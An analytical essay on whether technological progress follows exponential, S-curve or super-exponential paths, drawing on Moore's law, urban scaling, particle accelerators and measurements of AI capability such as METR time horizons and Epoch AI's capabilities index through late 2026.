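Moore's law originally referred to the number of transistors on a chip. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 of them in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, on two chips joined together. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years.

*The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the cost of reading DNA, describes trends like this as the sum of many S-curves, each belonging to a different innovation. The transistor is an example. By the early 2000s, its insulating layer was only about five atoms thick and leaked current. Thinning the layer further no longer worked, so Intel changed the material in 2007. Flat transistors then began to leak too much in another way, and from 2012 Intel sold chips in which the current runs through upright fins. Since 2022, manufacturers have begun to surround the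 current's path on all sides. Each design could be improved only so far, but another was ready each time one was needed.

Chip companies kept up this pace by using Moore's law to plan their research, so they started work on the next design long before the current one reached its limits. They also had customers who would pay for every generation, which the builders of fast aircraft did not. But staying on schedule took more and more money and researchers. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, according to a rule of thumb known as Rock's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

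Moore's law has therefore been flattening for decades on Foster's chart, which plots performance against effort. It stayed straight when plotted against time because companies kept hiring more people to work on it. This matters for the argument that technology feeds on itself, because a steady trend may come less from feedback from better technology than from a growing workforce.

### The choice of unit

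Computing shows every pattern in this section, depending on what one counts.

| What is measured | Pattern |
|---|---|
| The best chip from one manufacturer | Steps, one for each new model |
| Processor clock speed | About 240-fold growth from 1985 to 2004, then less than a doubling in twenty years |
| Transistors per chip | Roughly exponential since 1971 |
| Computing per dollar since 1900, by any method | Faster than exponential over long periods |

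The last row uses the same scale as Kurzweil, who treated all integrated circuits as a single S-curve. Farmer and Lafond cite similar long-run studies and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

Costs need a consistent unit as well. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product it was in 1950, though making it cleaner and safer has added to the price. Televisions have changed so much that their falling price doesn't reflect most of the improvement. Farmer and Lafond would have liked to correct for this, but dropping every doubtful case would have left them with little data.

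The S-curve theory is hard to refute because people can choose what counts as a single technology. Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress* explains slow economic growth as the sum of many S-curves that rise at different times, but admits that fine enough definitions can make the boundaries between them look arbitrary. If a trend continues, someone can divide it into shorter curves afterwards and say that each one levelled off. The theory is testable only if people define the technology before they see the data, as Sood and his colleagues did when they held back the last five years of data. A gap between one curve and the next is harder to remove by changing definitions. No crewed aircraft has broken the SR-71's official speed record since 1976, however one divides the history of flight.

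## What overall trend does a succession of S-curves produce?

A succession of S-curves can produce exponential growth, a singularity or a slowdown, depending on how often new curves arrive and how much each one adds. The overall trend that the overlapping curves trace is called their envelope.

Like Kurzweil, Vinge relied on the envelope instead of any single curve. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* places hardware progress "atop the curves of individual technologies", and its forecast of superhuman intelligence assumes only that the overall trend lasts a few more decades.

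### One set of technologies, four schedules

Suppose every new technology multiplies capability by ten and then stops improving. Capability starts at 1, and the first new technology arrives after five years. After n arrivals capability is 10^n, so the overall trend depends only on the gaps between arrivals.

| Gaps between arrivals | Envelope | Arrivals by year 10 | By year 20 | By year 24 | By year 50 |
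|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 years | 10^(t/5), exponential | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 20% shorter each time | (1 − t/25)^(−10.3), singularity at year 25 | 2 | 7 | 14 | Past the singularity |
| 5/n years | About 10^(0.56 × e^(t/5)), doubly exponential | 3 | 30 | 67 | 12,366 |
| 20% longer each time | (1 + t/25)^12.6, a power of time | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With constant gaps, capability doubles every year and a half. If the gaps shrink by 20% each time, they add up to

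5 + 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 years,

so infinitely many technologies arrive by year 25. Each arrival multiplies the level by ten and cuts the time left by 20%, which makes the envelope a hyperbola. It is almost the same curve as the power law with r = 1.1, except that it starts at about 41% growth a year instead of 10%. Gaps that lengthen by 20% correspond to an r of about 0.92.

Gaps of 5/n years (5, 2.5, 1.67 and so on) also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit, so they don't meet Ord's condition for a singularity. Even so, for most of the 25 years, this schedule has produced far more technologies than the schedule with the singularity. The schedule with the singularity catches up only about nine seconds before the end of year 25, when each has produced 82 technologies.

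### When later technologies add less

On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the envelope is the logarithm of the gain from each curve, divided by the time between curves. Smaller gains can therefore cancel the effect of new curves arriving sooner.

Suppose a new technology arrives every five years, but each adds half as many powers of ten to capability as the one before. The first multiplies capability by 10, the next by 3.2 and the one after that by 1.8. The powers of ten add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so capability never exceeds 100 times its starting level. The envelope is then a Gompertz curve, which is a type of S-curve. Modis had this case in mind when he argued that the succession also levels off.

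If these shrinking gains come with gaps that shrink by 20%, infinitely many technologies arrive by year 25, but capability still stops at 100.

Gains can also shrink without creating a ceiling. If the nth technology multiplies capability by 10^(1/n), capability eventually passes every finite level. But with a new technology every five years, it takes a century to reach about 4,000 times the starting level. Steady tenfold gains would have multiplied capability by 10^20 in that time.

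The overall trend also depends on whether technologies replace one another or work together. When a jet replaces a propeller aircraft, total performance behaves roughly like a sum, and the relative growth rate of a sum is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their size. When a better chip runs a better program, their effects multiply, and their relative growth rates add. Overall growth can then speed up simply because more technologies are improving at once, whereas if technologies replace one another, it speeds up only if some new technology grows faster than any earlier one did.

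*Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* gives an equation in which raising the ceiling of an S-curve produces a singularity. A population p grows at a speed proportional to p(K − p), where K is the ceiling. If K rises in proportion to a power of p greater than 1, such as p², the population becomes infinite in finite time. But in this equation, a higher ceiling also makes growth faster. The more common equation for an S-curve, with a speed of rp(1 − p/K), limits the relative growth rate to r, so raising K can keep growth exponential but can't make it faster than that.

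### A fixed set of S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a theorem about multiplying a fixed number of S-curves together. Their formula is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα),

where x is time, k is the number of curves and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The inflection points are α apart, and α is at least 2. The theorem divides the history of f into three stages:

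- Up to x = 0, f grows like e^(kx), to within a factor of five.
- From then until the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), which keeps rising but at a falling relative rate.
- After the last inflection point, f is between ¼ and 1, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

This happens because the relative growth rates of curves add when the curves are multiplied. Each curve grows at a relative rate of nearly 1 while it is far below its ceiling, ½ at its inflection point and almost 0 later. The product of k curves therefore starts at a relative rate of nearly k and loses about 1 each time a curve saturates.

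For example, suppose five curves each grow at 10% a year at first, with inflection points at years 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250. Their product starts out growing at an instantaneous rate of 50% a year. The rate falls to 40% by year 75, 30% by year 125, 20% by year 175 and 10% by year 225, and is below 1% by year 275. The product's second derivative nevertheless stays positive until about year 250, so until then the product keeps accelerating in absolute terms while its relative growth rate falls.

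In the theorem, unlike in the tenfold model, all the curves grow from the beginning. In year 0, the fifth curve is tiny, but it already grows at its full 10% a year and contributes as much to the overall growth rate as any other. In the tenfold model, a technology that hasn't arrived multiplies capability by 1 and contributes nothing to growth. A smooth version of such a technology would multiply capability by 1 + 9σ, which rises from 1 to 10 as σ rises from 0 to 1.

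Ge and colleagues fitted AI data with a model that does include a factor of this kind, 1 plus a term for reasoning, so that reasoning has no effect on AI models without it. They dropped the 1 when they simplified the model before proving the theorem. The steady decline in relative growth is therefore a property of the simplified product, and would not necessarily occur if technologies arrived one after another.

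The conclusion that growth ends follows from fixing k in advance. Ge and colleagues accept that further breakthroughs could keep progress exponential, but say these breakthroughs are not guaranteed.

### Cities that need ever faster innovation

The physicist Luís Bettencourt and his co-workers applied a similar argument to cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes using the formula

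Y = Y₀N^β,

where N is population and Y is a total for the whole city, such as its wages. If β is above 1, the total rises more than in proportion to population.

| Quantity | β | A city with twice the people has |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 2.4 times as many |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | 2.2 times as many |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 2.2 times as much |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | Twice as much |
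| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 1.8 times as much |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | 1.7 times as many |

They then assumed that a city spends its resources Y on maintaining its residents, at a cost of R per person per unit of time, and on adding new ones, at a cost of E each. This gives the growth equation

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N.

If β is below 1, population follows an S-curve and levels off. If β equals 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the city produces more than it needs for maintenance, population heads for a finite-time singularity.

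No city can get there, because resources run out first. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that the city then stagnates and collapses unless a major innovation resets the equation. The reset starts a new cycle of growth, which heads for a later singularity. They estimate the time from the start of a cycle to its singularity as roughly

50 × (population in millions)^(1−β) years,

and the next innovation has to come before then. A larger city has less time, so innovations must arrive ever faster.

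With β = 1.12, if a city doubles in size during each cycle, each cycle is 8% shorter than the one before. If the first cycle takes 50 years, infinitely many cycles fit into about 625 years. Each innovation avoids one singularity, but the time between innovations shrinks towards zero, which produces another singularity, as in the schedule with shrinking gaps.

This crowding happens only if costs stay the same, but Bettencourt and colleagues allow an innovation to change them. The time to the singularity is roughly proportional to E, the cost of adding a person. If that cost rose by about 9% with each doubling of the city, for instance because children spent longer in education, the cycles would stop getting shorter.

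As evidence, they show that New York City's population went through successively shorter periods of super-exponential growth, which they fit with β = 1.09. But New York had 7.9 million residents in 1950 and only 8.8 million in 2020. Because the theory predicts stagnation when innovations come too late, it can account for both acceleration and stagnation, which makes it hard to test with one city.

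The evidence for the exponents is also weaker than it looks. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed the economic output of 366 US metropolitan areas. The power law accounts for 96% of the variation in total output, but it would account for 94% even if output per person had nothing to do with city size, because bigger cities contain more people. For output per person, a logarithm or an S-curve fits about as well as the power law. In the growth equation, the logarithm leads to doubly exponential growth and the S-curve leads to ordinary exponential growth in large cities, neither of which has a singularity.

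Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) reply in *The hypothesis of urban scaling* that the logarithm makes absurd predictions for small places. For example, it implies that US towns with fewer than about 200 people produce no patents. They still prefer the power law, but concede that the two growth curves are very hard to tell apart except close to the singularity.

A more basic objection is that the growth equation needs an exponent for one city over time, while the table compares many cities at one date. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) reports that the two exponents can differ greatly. Each city's built-up area grew roughly in proportion to its population, which means an exponent of about 1, but comparing 19 cities at one date gives only 0.5 to 0.7. For total wages in 363 US metropolitan areas, the comparison between cities gives about 1.13,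 while the average for individual cities over time is 4 to 5. Wages also rise for reasons unrelated to a city's size, so the larger figure doesn't measure the effect of population either. These objections don't refute the argument that super-exponential growth needs ever faster innovation, but nobody has shown that actual cities grow this way.

### A bend that looks like the start of a singularity

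An envelope can curve upwards on a logarithmic scale even when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* describes the switch from one exponential to a faster one as two straight lines joined by a super-exponential curve.

Suppose an old technology grows at an instantaneous rate of 10% a year and a new one at 40%, and the new one starts at a thousandth of the old one's size. Their combined size grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each technology.

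| Year | New technology's share of the total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 2% | 10.6% |
| 15 | 8% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 29% | 18.6% |
| 25 | 64% | 29.3% |
| 30 | 89% | 36.7% |
| 40 | 99% | 39.8% |

Neither technology's percentage growth rate rises, yet the growth rate of the total more than doubles between years 15 and 25. A hyperbola that matches the growth rates in years 20 and 25 becomes infinite around year 34. By then the actual rate is about 39% and has almost stopped rising. The growth rate follows an S-curve, and a forecaster who sees only the steep part can easily mistake it for a lasting trend. Hanson's transitions between growth modes work the same way.

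This makes evidence against a single exponential hard to interpret. An analysis quoted in *singularity as phase transition* (2011) rejects steady exponential growth in all six of its data sets, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. More often than not, a hyperbola fits better than Kurzweil's double exponential. But a few switches between exponentials would also lead the test to reject a steady rate, so the result doesn't show that growth will keep speeding up.

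Super-exponential growth can even end in a fall. Foresight Institute notes that it is common in financial markets, where it usually indicates a bubble. Investors buy because others are buying, and the price rises ever faster until they stop. Foresight Institute expected investors to pour money into AI in much the same way once it became useful enough. The extra money would speed up measured progress, which could slow again when spending stopped rising.

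### What could limit the supply of new curves?

The answer to the dispute therefore depends on whether new technologies will keep arriving, how quickly, and how much each will add. The S-curve of any single technology doesn't show any of this.

The gaps between technologies depend partly on research effort. Suppose that each new technology in the tenfold model takes 20% more research than the one before. If research proceeds at a constant speed, each gap is 20% longer than the last and capability grows only as a power of time. If each technology also makes research 20% faster, the gaps stay at five years and growth is exponential. If it makes research 50% faster, each gap is 20% shorter than the last, because 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and the singularity comes at year 25. Without these speedups, hiring can keep the gaps at five years for a while, but the research workforce has to grow by about 3.7%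 a year. Chip companies similarly kept Moore's law going by employing ever more researchers.

New technologies might also become easier to find because there are more old ones to combine. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, assume that each invention combines k earlier ones and that older inventions gradually become less useful. If N is the number of inventions and γ measures how quickly they age, then

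dN/dt is proportional to N^((1−γ)k).

The number of inventions reaches infinity in finite time if (1 − γ)k is above 1. For pairs of inventions (k = 2), the condition holds when γ is below ½.

If each new invention reduces the usefulness of all older ones by a constant percentage, the number of inventions grows hyperbolically at first, but eventually only recent inventions are worth combining, and new ones arrive at a constant rate. Capability would still grow exponentially if each invention multiplied it by the same factor.

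Solé and colleagues also fitted a hyperbola to US patents since 1980, and the curve reaches a singularity in 2027. From the end of 2010 to mid-2024, it rises almost fivefold, but the actual total grew by about half, to 12 million. More possible combinations evidently don't guarantee more inventions, and may even make the search for them harder. Strange Loop Canon argues that a breakthrough often has to wait until several other technologies are ready, as railways waited for cheap steel, and that each technology it depends on adds to the number of combinations to explore.

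Particle accelerators show how cost can end a long succession of S-curves. In *Big and Small* (2010), the astronomer Ron Ekers describes how each type of accelerator improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling and physicists introduced another. Across successive types, beam energy also grew exponentially, rising by a factor of 10^10 in 60 years. Palmer, in *High Energy Colliders*, puts the increase at about 33-fold per decade and expected the Large Hadron Collider at CERN to continue the trend in 2005.

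The LHC started three years later than that, and *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) reports that progress had slowed drastically since the early 1990s. The Tevatron, near Chicago, reached a collision energy of 1.8 trillion electronvolts in the late 1980s. The LHC reached 13.6 trillion in 2022, about seven and a half times as much. At the old pace, the increase would have been more than 400-fold. (Palmer's figure is for the beam energy needed to produce the same collisions in a stationary target, which rises with the square of the collision energy.)

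According to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018), the cost per unit of collision energy fell 200-fold between a 1959 CERN machine and the LHC. But energy rose about 2,000-fold, so the total cost still rose roughly tenfold, to about 4 billion Swiss francs. Burton Richter, who helped build the first colliders, warned in *High Energy Colliding Beams; What Is Their Future?* (2014) that without much cheaper technology "we will price ourselves out of the market". In *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018), Florio, Bastianin and Castelnovo list possible successors, including accelerators that use waves in a plasma, but consider it uncertain which will become available and when.

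Organisation can also raise a cost ceiling. Ekers describes how research moved from individuals to institutes, then to national and finally international facilities, each able to pay for what the previous one couldn't. No larger funder remains after international facilities. He also concludes, in reasoning he calls "rather simplified", that all active fields must still be growing exponentially because the others have died out. If so, collections of impressive envelopes are a biased sample, since people rarely plot the progress of fields that failed to find a successor.

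Physical limits determine how many curves remain. Light travels about 300,000 times as fast as the SR-71, so aircraft and spacecraft have room for only five more tenfold gains in speed. A faster schedule only means reaching that limit sooner. In the tenfold model, the fifth technology arrives after 11 years if the nth gap is 5/n years, 17 years if each gap is 20% shorter than the last, 25 years if the gaps are constant, and 37 years if each gap is 20% longer than the last. For capabilities whose physical limits are unknown or very distant, research effort and cost are likely to limit progress first.

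## Which curve fits the measurements of AI progress?

Forecasters have mostly argued about the shape of the curve, because nobody knows how far AI is from its limits and its record is too short to show many technologies replacing one another. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons accounted for 98% of their variation. At that pace, the horizon would grow from an hour to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in a little over four years.

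METR revised its task set in January 2026, and the recent trend became faster. METR reports these doubling times:

| Models in the fit | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Yearly growth on revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time in METR's measurements roughly halves when the fit leaves out models from before 2024, whereas on a single exponential it would stay the same. Part of this comes from the change in METR's tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Both sets show faster progress since 2024, but they share most of their tasks, so they aren't independent evidence.

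### Why METR drew an exponential

METR says it chose an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejected the logistic curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. Small changes in the data also produce very different estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling when only the early part of the curve is available. At a horizon of one hour, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 hours would have been about 10% below an exponential, and one with a ceiling of 100 hours about 1% below. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which is too wide to detect either difference.

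The newest models matter most for choosing a curve, but their time horizon estimates are the least reliable. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR also examined how much the results depend on its own choices. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Using other formulas for how success falls with task length lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human completion times probably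 inflate the horizons as well, perhaps by enough to justify a further cut of about 30%, though METR could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%.

Most of these corrections would lower the newest horizons more than the older ones and so make the recent trend less steep. But the doubling time would still be far shorter than seven months. From GPT-4o in May 2024, whose horizon was about 5 minutes, to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every 88 days, or about every 98 days with the lower figure for Opus 4.6.

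### A forecast plateau and its outcome

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a plateau fitted METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that had set records and fitted a single S-curve,

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the time horizon, d the release date, γ the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and timing. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared.

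They did not publish a ceiling, but the inflection date implies one. At the inflection point σ is ½, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve therefore passed through a little over 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June and would level off at about three and a half hours.

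Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that limit. In December 2025, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes, almost five hours, for its time horizon, but the newest model in the preprint is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November. One measurement with a wide margin of error was not decisive. METR's revised tasks also raised the horizons of the mid-2025 models, which would lift the implied limit to roughly five and a half hours. The single S-curve has still failed as a forecast, because Opus 4.6 then reached about twice this higher limit and Mythos Preview about three times.

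Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with two S-curves:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base ability comes from larger models and more data, while the second factor, reasoning, matters only for reasoning models. The fit placed the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

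METR's original exponential puts the time horizon at five to six hours in early July 2026. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, and reasoning was about halfway to its ceiling, the horizon could at most about double from there, to about 11 hours. Mythos Preview had already passed that in May. This refutation is less secure than that of the single S-curve, because it depends on a measurement at the edge of METR's range.

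A curve with such a low ceiling fit so well because Ge and colleagues judged the curves by their squared errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm. Taking square roots gives each curve's typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves, for base and reasoning ability | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
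| Two flexible curves (splines) | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials | 54 minutes |

Measuring a curve's errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. If a curve gives 4 minutes for a model measured at 8, it is off by a factor of two but by only 4 minutes. If it is 10% off for a model measured at three hours, it misses by 18 minutes, and the squared error is about twenty times as large. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is much larger than the second.

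A logistic curve that matches the time horizons of 2025 and levels off at three and a half hours puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at roughly 15 seconds. METR estimated more than five minutes, about twenty times as long. Yet this miss adds less to the total error than a ten-minute miss for a 2025 model. The S-curve's low total error therefore mostly reflects its fit to about a year of data, which is too little to distinguish a plateau from a temporary straight stretch.

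The errors can't be used to rank the other shapes either. The model with two exponentials can reproduce METR's exponential almost exactly if its reasoning term is negligible, yet its typical error is three times as large. That can happen only because Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part models to the success rates on individual tasks but scored them on the time horizon.

They acknowledge most of this. They say that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair, that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. They were right that the forecasts were fragile, although METR's own forecast turned out to be too slow.

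The table compares the exponentials by starting each one from Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes on the revised tasks in November 2025, and giving the date when it reaches 16 hours.

| Curve | Reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, one S-curve | Never |
| Ge and colleagues, two S-curves | Never |
| Doubling every 196 days | October 2026 |
| Doubling every 131 days | June 2026 |
| Doubling every 89 days | April 2026 |
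| METR's estimate for Mythos Preview | By May 2026 |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that in January she expected a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

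### Curves faster than an exponential

If doubling times are shrinking, a hyperbola might fit. On a hyperbola, the doubling time is proportional to the time left before the singularity, so it falls in a straight line to zero. If the horizon doubled every seven months around mid-2021 and every 89 days around the start of 2025, extending that decline gives a singularity in July 2027.

The same hyperbola implies about nine doublings of the horizon between November 2025 and November 2026. METR's tasks cannot measure horizons that long, but the ECI gives a rough check. The best score rose by about 20 points in that year. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so the rise amounts to about four doublings. The rule dates from the index's launch in 2025 and may no longer hold, but it would have to be wrong by more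 than a factor of two for this hyperbola to fit. A later singularity remains possible, since a hyperbola far from its singularity is hard to tell from an exponential.

Another case for a singularity uses the human-relative horizon, the longest tasks on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. Both become less reliable as tasks get longer. If the logarithm of the odds of success is a₁ − b₁ log t for the AI and a₂ − b₂ log t for the testers, the two lines cross where

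log t = (a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂).

Suppose the AI leads by 2 units on one-minute tasks, but its success falls faster as tasks get longer. If the slopes differ by 0.5, the lines cross at e^4 minutes, or just under an hour. If they differ by 0.2, the lines cross at e^10 minutes, or about 370 hours. At 0.1, they cross at e^20 minutes, or more than 900 years. If the slopes are equal, the lines never cross and the horizon is infinite.

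In the LessWrong thread *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a commenter who had forecast such an infinite horizon writes that the AI slope basically caught up with the human one in Claude 4.5. The commenter also calls the trend noisy, and across all companies it became statistically significant only with Opus 4.5. The noise arises because the formula divides by a small, uncertain number, so moving the estimated slope by 0.1 can turn a horizon of days into one of centuries. The commenter therefore preferred to extrapolate the horizon instead of the slope.

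The statistician Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). His Bayesian model estimates a difficulty for each task, so a task can be harder or easier for AI than its length suggests. He then modelled the growth of ability as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off, and all four fitted the data about equally well. But the straight line has AI reaching tasks of 125 years of human work between 2031 and 2033, while the quadratic has it reaching them between 2028 and 2031.

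### A new line from 2024

All these curves assume that one process produced the whole record. Alternatively, a new technology may have started its own curve partway through. Epoch AI found a breakpoint in the ECI in April 2024, when growth in the best score rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. At 5 points per doubling of the horizon, those rates correspond to doubling every 230 days and every 120 days, fairly close to what METR measured before and after 2024.

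Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration, even though OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the breakpoint. Breakpoint models often require the two lines to meet. If scores jumped, such a model can account for the jump only by starting the steeper line earlier. With speeds of 8 and 15 points a year, a three-point jump in September is enough to move the breakpoint back to April.

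In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted scores that had not been used to fit them. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. In the table, y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning if y is the logarithm of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | Exponential growth |
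| Reasoning split | A separate line for reasoning models | A jump to another exponential |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | A switch to another exponential |
| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slightly faster than exponential |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Relative growth rate rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Relative growth rate rises |
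| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Doubly exponential growth |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later scores. They then added one model at a time, refitting the curves after each addition, until they reached the end of the data. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the six months after each fit. Because frequent releases can look like fast progress, they prepared four versions of the data. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of three companies. Their main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

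Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

This result supports a succession of technologies over one smoothly accelerating curve, but the margin is small. When the researchers removed individual data points, several faster-than-linear curves sometimes fit better, and they concluded that they could not determine a growth rate. The reasoning split also relies on extra information, a label for each model as reasoning or not. Nobody could have used it in mid-2024, when there were no reasoning models to fit a line to, and it doesn't predict when the next break will come.

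None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and Epoch AI constrained five of them so that they could speed up but not slow down. The test therefore compared steady progress with faster progress, and would not have found an S-curve like that of Ge and colleagues. It does show that progress on each side of the break was close to a straight line, without the flattening that a chain of S-curves would eventually produce.

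### What caused the break?

Several changes came within a few months of one another. Companies used more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and companies let them use more inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer. Epoch AI does not try to separate these causes.

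A switch to step-by-step reasoning could explain a single jump, but a permanently steeper line would require a cause that keeps growing, such as rising spending on reinforcement learning or longer reasoning in each new model.

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before, and credits reinforcement learning for the faster growth. It expects this faster growth to end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power. Suppose a company's total training compute quadruples every year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. Raising that share to 10% in the first year gives reinforcement learning 40 times as much compute, and raising it to 50% in the second year gives it another 20-fold increase. After that, raising the share to 100% would add only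 one doubling beyond the fourfold yearly growth of the total.

This explanation implies an S-curve with an approximate date for the slowdown, so measurements can test it. Slower growth by the end of 2027 would support it, but continued growth at the present speed would require another cause.

The effect of inference compute is harder to isolate. If longer reasoning caused the acceleration, models with a fixed budget should show less of it. WeirdML, which tightly limits attempts and tools, shows no acceleration. But recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions either, so the WeirdML result is consistent with either longer reasoning or reinforcement learning as the cause of acceleration elsewhere.

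A third possibility is that the tests created the break. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had very few tasks between two and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six in that range, most of them cybersecurity contests. According to the post, Anthropic may have held back on cybersecurity skills for safety reasons, and a company could lengthen its models' horizons considerably by training on these contests. Lewis's argument that new benchmarks arrived together with reasoning models raises the same possibility for the ECI.

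The results of individual companies count against this explanation. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's models had produced the 2024 break and that Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check that uses one model at each end of each period.

| Company | Until mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to late 2025 | Late 2025 to November 2026 |
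|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 points a year (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o) | 15 (GPT-4o to GPT-5.2) | At least 18 (GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 11 points a year (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 14 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5) | 25 (Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2) |

The first figure is very uncertain because GPT-3.5's score has a confidence interval of 18 points. Before mid-2024, OpenAI's scores could have been rising by anywhere from 3 to 11 points a year. Even so, OpenAI's progress sped up by about a third or more, while Anthropic's sped up by about a fifth. Epoch AI scores both companies' models on the same scale, so a flaw in the scale alone should have bent both lines at about the same time. The scale could still have exaggerated the break in OpenAI's line if the company's first reasoning models were unusually good at the new tests.

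### Measurements from late 2026

The latest scores may show a second break. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 on 9 November, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 is above the trend of earlier reasoning models, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point".

A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, at 154. At a steady 15 points a year, the record would have reached about 169 by November 2026, 5 points below the actual figure. A steadily increasing speed fits the measurements better. If progress averaged 8 points a year around early 2023 and 15 around early 2025, and its speed kept increasing at the same rate, the gain over the past year would be about 20 points, which matches the measured gain.

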